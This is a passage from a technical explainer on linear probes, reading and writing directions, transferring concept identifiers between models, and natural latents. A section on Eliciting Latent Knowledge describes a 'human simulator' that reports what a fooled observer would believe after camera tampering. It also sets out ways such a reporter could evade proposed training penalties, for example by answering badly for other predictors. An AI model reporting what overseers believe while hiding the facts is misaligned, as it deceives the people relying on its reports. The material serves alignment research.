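The condition applies to convex penalties but not to every measure of success. A threshold classified the exclusive-or correctly in 75% of cases despite the equal means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it. For example, if three inputs with the concept score 1, 1 and 1, and three without it score 0, 0 and 3, both averages are 1, but the input with the concept scores higher in two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half for guessing. In practice, the means of a finite sample nearly always differ a little by chance, so a probe has to beat the constant guess on new examples.

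### The shoe-height vector

*Translating between Latent Spaces* estimated a direction from just two inputs. It used FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and two variational autoencoders, one larger than the other. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a picture into a point in the latent space, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that point. Both latent spaces had 20 dimensions, of which the smaller model usually used 5 and the larger 10.

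The post constructs a "shoe height" vector from two versions of a picture of a shoe. The first has its pixel values rounded to remove texture and shading, and the second is the same image with two white pixels added on top of the shoe. The vector is the difference between the encodings of the two images, which is a difference of class means with one example in each class.

To test the vector, they moved along it in small steps and decoded each point. In the smaller model the shoe grew taller, and the vector also roughly worked when they started from an ordinary picture of a shoe. Far from the starting point, the pictures stopped making sense. They had expected this because these models encode concepts nonlinearly, so a single direction is at best a local approximation.

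In the larger model, moving along the height vector also made the shoe brighter. The contributors tried to separate the two concepts by finding a brightness vector and applying Gram-Schmidt, a standard procedure for making vectors perpendicular. The attempts failed, and moving along the brightness vector made the shoe both brighter and taller than moving along the height vector had.

The post does not establish the cause. The pair of pictures may be partly responsible, because two extra white pixels also add a little brightness. But orthogonalisation can fail even when both vectors are perfect, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that each unit of height moves the state by (1, 0) and each unit of brightness moves it by (1, 1). A shoe with height h and brightness b then has the state

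z = h(1, 0) + b(1, 1) = (h + b, b).

Brightness is the second coordinate, and height is the first coordinate minus the second. The reading direction for height is therefore (1, −1).

Gram-Schmidt makes two vectors perpendicular by subtracting from one its projection onto the other. Here, the height vector (1, 0) changes only height, and the brightness vector (1, 1) changes only brightness. The projection of the brightness vector onto the height vector is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1). Moving one unit along (0, 1) raises the shoe's brightness by 1 but also lowers its height by 1. If we start with brightness, as the post did, and make the height vector perpendicular to it, we get (½, −½), which makes the shoe taller but also darker.

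A reader of the post suggested instead adding a multiple of one vector to the other and adjusting the multiple by eye until the unwanted change disappears. In the invented example, this would work even with a contaminated height vector. Suppose the measured vector is (1.5, 0.5), the true height vector plus half the brightness vector. Subtracting half the brightness vector gives (1, 0) again, and someone could find that multiple by watching the decoded pictures. Gram-Schmidt subtracts the whole brightness vector and returns (½, −½). The reader also asked whether the two vectors might be almost parallel, in which case the adjustment would leave a vector close to zero.

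### Reading and writing directions

A reading direction gives a concept's value through a dot product, while a writing direction is the direction the state moves when that concept changes and other concepts stay fixed. For example, the dot product with (1, −1) measures the shoe's height perfectly, but moving the state along the parallel vector (½, −½) is a poor way to make the shoe taller.

| Concept | Writing direction | Reading direction |
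|---|---|---|
| Height | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Brightness | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

For a height reading to be unaffected by brightness, its reading direction must be perpendicular to the writing direction for brightness, but it doesn't have to be parallel to the writing direction for height. If there are as many concepts as dimensions and the columns of a matrix A are their writing directions, the columns of (A⁻¹)ᵀ are the reading directions.

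Haufe and colleagues made this distinction for brain recordings, where they call the reading vectors filters and the writing vectors patterns. One of their examples has the same form as the shoe example. The first sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). Anyone who treated these weights as a map of the brain would conclude that the second sensor also records the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. The same weights are right for a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode the signal.

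They also show how to convert one kind of vector into the other. For a single concept, the writing direction a is proportional to the covariance between the activation and the score:

a ∝ Σ_z w,

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of all the activations. In their two-coordinate case, w was (1, 2) and the conversion gives a vector parallel to (1, 0). The two directions coincide if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues note that the channels in real brain recordings are almost never uncorrelated.

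The disagreement between the fitting methods now makes more sense. Linear discriminant analysis estimates a reading direction. The difference of class means estimates a writing direction, as long as the two groups of inputs have the same average for every other concept. *LEACE* uses both. For a concept with two values, its formula for erasing the concept is

r(z) = z − (μ₁ − μ₀) × w·(z − μ) / w·(μ₁ − μ₀),

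where μ is the overall mean and w is the direction from linear discriminant analysis. The formula reads the concept along w and subtracts it along μ₁ − μ₀. Earlier methods removed a direction by orthogonal projection, but *LEACE* proves that this formula changes the activations less, on average, than any other linear edit that makes the class means equal.

An experiment by Rajendran and colleagues fits this account. They tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully by adding a vector to its activations. The model scored 25.7% on a multiple-choice test without the vector, 27.0% when the vector was a probe's weights, and 28.8% when it was the difference of class means. The comparison between the two vectors is imperfect because the runs used different step sizes and the difference of means changed the model's predictions much more overall.

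Park and colleagues derive the same distinction for the final vector of a language model. The model stores an output vector g(y) for every token y, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(z·g(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

z·(g(queen) − g(king)).

So the difference between the two output vectors is a reading direction for gender in this context. If the differences for "woman" and "man" and all similar pairs point the same way, the same reading direction works for all of them. The corresponding writing direction has a positive dot product with the reading direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the reading directions of concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as language.

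Their analysis also explains why right angles are a poor guide. If we multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix M and all the activations by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, every dot product z·g(y) and every prediction stays the same. But the angles between concepts can change, so training on predictions can't determine them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the claim that models represent concepts linearly as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

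Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary inner product with one under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the output vectors, and the inverse of that matrix turns a reading direction into a writing direction. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including gender, capitalisation, verb forms and pairs of languages. The word pairs for each concept shared a direction, except those for the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction for French and Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the direction for gender did not. When they added the writing direction for gender to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and the odds of "King" against "king" barely changed.

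These results cover only the model's last vector, not its intermediate layers. The method also needs concepts with two values, and pairs of single tokens that differ in those values. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. More seriously, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. If so, finding that two concepts are perpendicular under the new inner product is weak evidence about their meaning. The change from "king" to "queen" is better evidence because it shows in the model's output.

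### Why linear readers so often work

The definition of an identifier doesn't require it to be linear, and a network could store its concepts in any code that its later layers can read. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer an explanation for why linear readers succeed anyway. They assume that text comes from hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic, tense and sentiment. Let k be a complete list of these values. Once k is fixed, the prompt o and the next token y are independent. The argument then has four steps:

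1. An ideally trained model predicts the true probabilities. For any two tokens, z·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) therefore equals log p(y₁ | o) − log p(y₀ | o).
2. Suppose z has m coordinates. If m + 1 tokens have output vectors whose differences from one another are linearly independent, the resulting m equations determine z. The activation is then a linear function of the tokens' log-probabilities.
3. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | o) = log p(k | o) + log p(y | k) − log p(k | o, y) for every k. Averaging over k with the weights p(k | y) turns the first term into a weighted sum of the log-posteriors log p(k | o), with weights that do not depend on the prompt. The second term becomes a constant for each token, and the third is an error term.
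4. If the error term is nearly the same for all the chosen tokens, it almost cancels in the differences, which leaves

z ≈ A[log p(k | o)] + b.

The square brackets stand for a list with one log-posterior for each possible k. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every prompt.

Step 4 needs three further assumptions. The prompt and the next token together must almost determine the hidden concepts. The chosen tokens must reveal little about the concepts, so that replacing one token with another hardly changes the probabilities of the concept values. Adding either of two chosen tokens to the same prompt must also give nearly the same log-posteriors.

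*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a more useful form of the result by assuming that the prompt alone almost determines the concepts. The activation z is then approximately a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of the individual concepts. For a concept with two values, the difference between its two log-posteriors is the log-odds. If the mixture keeps this difference distinct from everything else, some linear function of z recovers it, and logistic regression is designed to fit these log-odds.

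This explanation covers the hidden concepts themselves, but not every function of them. If a and b are binary hidden concepts, the theorem gives a reason to expect a linear reader for each, but not for whether they differ.

The linear independence in step 2 is a reasonable assumption because random initialisation makes an exact dependence practically impossible. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. LLaMA-2-7B has activations with 4,096 coordinates, so the argument requires 4,097 tokens that are all nearly uninformative about the hidden concepts, but a word like "queen" is highly informative about gender and rank. Short prompts also leave many concepts undetermined. The theorem is probably best read as an idealised explanation of why linearity is common, and it can't guarantee that a given concept has a linear reader in a given model.

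*I Predict Therefore I Am* uses Park and colleagues' 27 concepts to test a consequence of the theorem. For each concept, Liu, Gong and colleagues computed the difference between activations that differ only in that concept and fitted a linear classifier to the same activations. If the theorem holds, each classifier should respond to its own concept's difference vector and much less to the others. They found this pattern in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. But the match between each classifier and its own vector is weak evidence, because both came from the same examples and a penalised classifier tends towards the difference of means whether or not the theorem holds. In their simulations, linear classifiers became more accurate when the observed data revealed more about the hidden concepts, which the theorem also predicts.

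*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives another possible explanation, attributing linearity to next-token training combined with a bias of gradient descent towards certain solutions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem about models that agree on the probability of every text: under specific conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all such models or in none. In that case, linearity would depend on what a model predicts, not on incidental details of its training.

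### Recovering concepts without labels for them

Even if activations are linear mixtures of log-posteriors, the theorem does not provide a way to undo the mixing without labelled examples, because many different sets of concepts and mixing matrices produce the same activations. There may also be more concepts than coordinates. *Concept Component Analysis* therefore adds the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one text. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared the features they recovered with the outputs of probes fitted to Park and colleagues' word pairs. The average correlation was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders, which learn rarely active features without linking them to probabilities.

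Rajendran and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by using more structured data. They start with a general dataset, such as pictures of all kinds of objects, and add datasets filtered for particular concepts, such as dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise, as long as its errors are normally distributed. The log-odds that an example came from a filtered dataset rather than the general one are a quadratic function of the concept values. With enough different filters, these functions determine the concepts, and n simple concepts need only n + 2 datasets. The recovered concepts can differ from the true ones only in their order and in the scale and zero point of their values. But this result assumes that concepts are linear in the latent space, while the two papers on next-token training derive linearity from other assumptions.

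Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the assumption of linearity. Their data consists of observations with class labels, such as pictures of sharks and turtles. Each class involves some of the hidden concepts, like a sleek body for sharks or a shell for turtles. The function that turns concepts into pictures can be almost any smooth function that never maps two sets of concept values to the same picture. In their first theorem, they compare two classes at a time and show that the concepts unique to either class can be separated from the rest, even if other concepts can't be recovered.

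Recovering every concept that depends on the class requires more variety among the classes. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class involves it and the remaining classes together involve every other concept. Zheng and colleagues prove that this condition, along with some technical ones, determines each concept up to its order in the list and an invertible function of its value.

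That function can be nonlinear, so the recovered variable for brightness might be the cube of the actual brightness. A threshold on it would still separate bright pictures from dark ones, but equal steps along it would not be equal steps in brightness. The recovered variables are also unlabelled, so someone has to look at the pictures that give each one high and low values to find out which one stands for "has a shell".

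## Carrying a concept from a person or one model to another

A latent space doesn't come with names for its concepts, so someone has to supply them, either by labelling inputs or by starting from another model in which the concept is easier to find. *Translating between Latent Spaces* suggests first identifying simple concepts in simple models, then using those to find harder concepts in larger models.

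### The transfer formula

Suppose two models receive the same inputs. Model 1 has the encoder l₁ and a correct identifier c₁, and model 2 has the encoder l₂. We want an identifier c₂ that agrees with c₁ on every input:

c₂(l₂(o)) = c₁(l₁(o)).

The right-hand side depends on the input o, but c₂ receives only the state z = l₂(o). If l₂ is invertible, then z determines the input, and o = l₂⁻¹(z). Substituting this into the right-hand side gives the formula in *Translating between Latent Spaces*:

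c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))).

For example, after four pictures of the ten-cell world, the cell-by-cell model is in the state (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0). The rules of this world can also be run backwards, so the state determines all four pictures. The object-centred model turns those pictures into (7, 5, 1), and its identifier returns the third coordinate, 1, which means rightward motion.

The post notes that invertibility is a strong assumption, because the latent space must then record everything observed without loss. It is also stronger than necessary. If histories can have any length, even the cell-by-cell encoder isn't invertible. The blue circles return to the same place and direction every 16 timesteps and the red circle every 10, so the whole world repeats every 80. A history of 4 pictures and the same history continued for another 80 therefore end in the same state, with the same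 blue velocity. Merging them loses no information about that velocity.

An exact c₂ exists if and only if inputs that produce the same state in model 2 always have the same concept value. In that case, c₂ can return the shared value for each state. If two such inputs had different values, c₂ would have to return both values for one state.

When model 2 merges inputs with different values, the best possible output is a probability:

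P(t = v | z) = the share of inputs with state z for which t(o) = v.

If a model stores only the latest picture of the circle world, the best identifier for rightward motion is correct in 9 of every 16 timesteps (56%). In two of those timesteps the blue pair is at an edge and can only move away from it, so the identifier gets both right. In the other 14, the pair is away from the edges and passes through each position once in each direction. The probability of rightward motion is therefore 1/2, and the identifier gets half of these timesteps right.

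A more basic limitation of the formula is that the existence of c₂ doesn't show that model 2 has the concept. The formula reconstructs the input and then runs model 1 on it, so model 1 computes the concept. Model 2 only has to preserve the information in the input, which even an untrained transformer almost surely does.

### Labelling with one model and fitting in another

In practice, one can find c₂ without inverting the encoder. For the circle world, the post proposes generating sequences of pictures, running both models on them, labelling each sequence with c₁, and fitting c₂ to model 2's states. This is ordinary probing with labels from another model. If c₂ comes from a limited reader class and works on new sequences, we learn something about model 2's encoding that we can't learn from the formula.

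The post conjectures that the number of examples needed depends on how similar the two models' abstractions are. If model 2 also kept blue velocity in a single coordinate, a few examples might be enough to find it. At the other extreme, a model could number the possible states of the world in random order and store only the current state's number. The learner could still recover the direction, but would have to see every state, because an example of one state would reveal nothing about the others.

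The conjecture can be tested only for a fixed reader class. If the labels 1 and 5 are swapped in the cell-by-cell model, its abstractions stay the same, but no linear reader is then correct on every state, however many examples it receives. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how well the encoding suits the reader as well as how similar the models are.

### Mapping one latent space onto another

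The middle of the formula, l₁(l₂⁻¹(z)), is a map from model 2's latent space to model 1's. If a simple function approximates this map, researchers can fit it on ordinary inputs without any concept labels, then reuse it for many concepts. Suppose that

z₁ ≈ Nz₂ + d,

where N is a matrix and d is a constant vector. A probe with the reading direction w in model 1 then has the score

w·z₁ ≈ (Nᵀw)·z₂ + w·d,

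so its reading direction in model 2 is Nᵀw. A writing direction needs the map from model 1 to model 2. If z₂ ≈ Mz₁ + b, a displacement a in model 1 becomes Ma in model 2. The constant b cancels because a displacement is the difference between two states.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both rules on three language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences, then transferred directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models, giving 12 cases.

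They scored probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the amount by which the receiving model's own probe exceeded chance. For example, if that probe scored 0.97, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.90. For steering, they added the difference of class means to the activations. The transferred vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and in 11 of the 12 cases this share was smaller than the probe's.

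This comparison favours the probes somewhat, because AUROC can't rise above 1. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% and beat the steering vectors in 9 cases. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The maps were also rough, explaining 48–70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13–47% on the texts about the concepts. A probe can still work after such a map if the map preserves the few directions the probe depends on, so a successful transfer doesn't show that the spaces match as a whole.

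Other experiments test more of the latent space. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a linear map with a constant offset to connect the early layers of a small language model to the late layers of a larger one from the same family. The combined model's error in predicting the next token was higher than the larger model's by 11% for a pair of GPT-2 models, 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma 2. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was nearly as accurate on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained on the larger model. Transferred steering vectors meant to change the language of a Gemma model's replies worked well for some languages and poorly for others. These transfers are relatively easy because models in one family share much of their design and training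 data.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) used more varied models. It fitted a linear map for each of the 20 ordered pairs of five models, using 128 inputs per map. It then tested each map on 32 new inputs, checking whether each mapped vector was closest to the target model's vector for the same input. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 97%, compared with 3% for guessing. The best map connected Mamba, which is not a transformer, with the transformer SmolLM2. This test is fairly coarse, though, so a map could pass it while losing a subtle concept.

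The method is useful when a probe exists for only one model. For example, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) trains a hallucination probe on one model's activations, then maps another model's activations into the first model's space and applies the probe there.

### Comparing angles

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids fitting a map. It describes each activation by its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to the activations of a fixed set of anchor inputs a₁, …, aₖ:

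r(o) = (cos(l(o), l(a₁)), …, cos(l(o), l(aₖ))).

If one latent space is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of another, r(o) is the same in both, so an identifier fitted to r(o) in one model works in the other without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that the method can connect models with different architectures or different random starting weights. It can also connect models for different languages if the anchors are translations of each other.

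The method fails if one space is an unevenly stretched copy of the other. Suppose the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation is (1, 1). The activation's cosine similarity to each anchor is 0.71, and rotating all three vectors leaves both similarities unchanged. Tripling the first coordinate of every vector changes them to 0.95 and 0.32. A fitted linear map could undo this stretching.

How much this matters depends on how close real models are to being rotations of each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) estimated, for each word, the direction at an intermediate layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 ordered pairs of language models, they fitted a rotation from one model's directions to the other's using 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

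Adding a word's vector also changes the scores of other words. For example, adding the vector for "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". At mid-depth, the changes from a rotated vector correlated at 0.78 with those from the receiving model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words before fitting the rotation, the correlation disappeared.

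They also rotated word vectors from language models into image classifiers never trained on text. A vector raised the odds of the matching class about twentyfold on average. In log-odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and related classes shared two-thirds of the increase. The vectors come from a model's output words or classes, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts that a model tracks without naming.

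Murphy and Brostow also explain why angles can be meaningful at intermediate layers, even though Park and colleagues showed that training on predictions leaves them undetermined in the final vector. Most current models rescale activations before later layers use them. Rotating the activations is compatible with this step, but stretching them along one axis generally isn't. A model's function therefore fixes the angles within that model. This argument doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that this happens because the models learn the same relations from the same world.

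### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is right, transferring concepts should become easier as models improve.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in the evidence. Some similarity scores rise with the number of coordinates even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned captions to images many times, repeated the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity above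 the level that chance usually produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 images with text. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A score based on whether each input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

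You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this comparison mixes two differences, because nearest neighbours are local and also do not depend on exact distances. They added a global score that does not depend on exact distances either. For each model, they found the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs, then counted the links that both networks contained. This score also rose with capability after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened at both the local and global scales.

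If models agree about which inputs are neighbours, that supports a modest kind of identifier transfer, in which an input takes the concept value of its neighbours. It doesn't guarantee that a probe's direction and threshold will carry over. However, the dispute is mainly about image and text models and whether similarity grows with capability, so a close resemblance between language models need not settle it.

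Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 language models from six families. CKA, corrected for small samples, stayed above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs of models. They also measured how a word's vector moves when the surrounding prompt concerns a topic such as feelings instead of a neutral one. Different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction explained only 7–15% of the variation. However, the pattern of which words move alike was partly shared across models. Similarities from one model helped predict how new words would move in another, while shuffled similarities did not. A single vector per concept is therefore an approximation, and a map fitted in one kind of context may work less well in another.

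### Translation without shared inputs

The methods so far require both models to process the same or matching inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each pair of models, they used two separate sets of a million texts and trained a translator with three main aims:

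- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones.
- Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

They then tested whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. For six of the 20 ordered pairs, the original vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs provide little evidence about the method. For the other 14, the original vectors essentially never matched, but the translated ones matched 82–100% of the time.

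Jha and colleagues also used the translated vectors to infer properties of the texts, such as the topics of tweets, by comparing these vectors with the second model's vectors for the topic names. This amounts to transferring identifiers without any shared inputs. But the translators' accuracy depended on the kind of text. From the model GTR to the model E5, it was 84% on text like the training data and 1% on patient records. Training was also unstable, and they kept the best of several attempts.

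### When two world models must share a variable

These experiments measure how similar particular models are. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one model's hidden variable must be recoverable from another's. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they may explain the observations with different hidden variables, A for Alice and B for Bob. The result uses two conditions:

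- Mediation: once the hidden variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the hidden variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a biased die, where X₁ is the first 100 rolls and X₂ is the next 100. Once the bias is known, the two sets of rolls are independent. Either set is also enough to estimate the bias reasonably well, so the bias approximately satisfies both conditions.

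If A satisfies redundancy and B satisfies mediation, then B determines A. The exact case has a short proof:

1. By redundancy, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix a value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. Two independent variables that are always equal can't vary. A therefore has only one possible value for each value of B.

Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every model Bob might have. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. The guarantee would then require X₁ to determine A, and by the same argument X₂ would have to determine A too. Wentworth and Lorell show that if the conditions nearly hold, little uncertainty about A remains once B is known.

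In the circle world, let X₁ be the positions of the blue circles at timesteps 1 and 2, and X₂ their positions at timesteps 3 and 4. Either pair is enough to determine the direction at timestep 1, so any hidden variable that makes the two pairs independent must also determine that direction. The cell-by-cell state at timestep 2 determines it, but the picture at that timestep usually doesn't.

The guarantee is only that Bob's hidden variable contains the information needed to determine A. Computing A from it could still be difficult, for example if the hidden variable is a raw recording of X₁. Natural latents also don't always exist, since an exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to become independent once we know some quantity that each of them determines. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably need more complicated structures, built from several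 latents.

### The person as model 1

A person also has a model of the world, and most labels for probes ultimately come from people. So we can treat the person as model 1, with l₁ as what they conclude from an input and c₁ as the answer they give. This works well if their conclusions are correct. It is difficult when a model has information about something the person can't observe.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the task of getting a model to report such facts, known as ELK. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and a planning algorithm looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor may represent the theft, because it has to account for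 the tampering to forecast the video. An identifier should read from the predictor's state whether the diamond is still there.

People can train a readout on examples whose answers they know, but at least two functions fit those examples. One reports the facts as the predictor represents them, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| Predicted events | Predicted video | The facts | The viewer's belief |
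|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond visible | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond visible | No | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center call these functions the direct translator and the human simulator. The two agree wherever the labels are right. Adding examples like the last row doesn't help if the labellers are fooled, because they would label those examples "yes" and only the human simulator would fit that label.

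The transfer formula produces the human simulator. With a person as model 1, c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))) reconstructs the video from the predictor's state and returns what the person would say after watching it. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem similarly, with one Bayes net for the predictor and another for the person. The human simulator translates the observations correctly between the two nets, then fills in everything else by reasoning as the person would.

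Natural latents don't remove the difficulty on their own. If the video is one of the two observable parts, redundancy requires it to show whether the diamond is there, and tampering breaks that condition. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes a more hopeful view, based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world tends to lead different minds to the same concepts. If AI systems keep such concepts in a consistent format, people could read the facts directly, which would solve ELK. The post acknowledges that the evidence from current models is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower reflected the change, but its text about Rome didn't mention the tower.

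### Proposed remedies

Giving people more cameras, more time or help from AI improves the labels because people are fooled less often. In the cases where they are fooled anyway, an identifier that predicts what these better-equipped people believe still fits every label.

Other remedies are meant to make training favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding identifiers whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a faked picture. The objection is that a human simulator can also vary its answers without tracking the facts, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider compatible with the video.

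A penalty for slow identifiers might also help, because reading a fact that the predictor has already computed could be faster than repeating a person's reasoning. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, this requires training examples with hard enough inference problems, and direct translation must save more time than any other way of speeding up the human simulator. Evidence that models share simple geometry gives some reason to expect direct reading to take little computation for familiar concepts. But this evidence comes from concepts that people can label, so it doesn't cover cases in which people are fooled.

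Another proposal penalises an identifier that works with many different predictors. A human simulator needs little from the predictor beyond the video, so it should transfer easily, while a direct translator depends on how one particular predictor stores its knowledge. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is connected to and giving bad answers for all the others. A related proposal rejects identifiers that help predict what people will say, but a human simulator could pass by doing its calculation in a scrambled form that doesn't help with those predictions.

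These objections describe worst cases. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that the Alignment Research Center could find such a case for every training strategy it had considered, but that these cases might not arise in practice. The Center received 197 proposals in its contest and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, its goals and the variables around it affect one another.

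*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. In deployment, users would request the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model learns how answers change as evaluators become better informed and continues the pattern beyond the best evaluator available. No label can confirm that it does, because the training data would be fitted equally well by a model that, when asked for the ideal evaluator's choice, gives the answer the best available evaluator would approve.

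## Concepts spread over many neurons

Most of the probes described so far combine all of an activation's coordinates, often thousands. Reading out a concept would be simpler if each concept had its own neuron, because an identifier could then check a single number. Early interpretability research found some neurons that worked this way, but also many that responded to unrelated things, and much of the field came to treat single neurons as unreadable. In 2026, several groups reexamined whether single neurons can be read.

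### Neurons and polysemantic neurons

In the loose sense, any coordinate of an activation is a neuron. Researchers who argue about whether neurons are readable usually mean something narrower. For each token, a transformer keeps a running total called the residual stream, which is a vector. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a further computation on that token alone. The MLP turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers h₁, …, hₙ and adds

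h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

to the stream, where each wₖ is a vector that stays the same for every input. An MLP neuron is one position in the longer list, and hₖ is its activation. Each neuron therefore has its own writing direction, wₖ. In many current models hₖ is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so some researchers study the two signs, or poles, separately.

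A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem seemed to be worse in language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still describe polysemanticity as widespread, and argue that methods which explain a neuron in a single pass do not capture it well.

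Polysemantic neurons can have a harmless cause. A feature is a quantity that a network stores along some direction. Suppose a network with two neurons stores two features, x₁ and x₂, along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The neurons then hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so both respond to both features. Half their sum is x₁ and half their difference is x₂, so a weighted sum of the neurons recovers each feature exactly, much as the sum of the ten cells gave the blue circles' direction.

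The other possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take three features that are either on (1) or off (0), and store them in two dimensions along

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

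These vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The state is z = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. The dot product of any two different directions is −½, so reading the first feature gives

z·v₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2.

The last two terms are interference from the other features. An identifier that answers "on" when the score is above 0.25 does the following:

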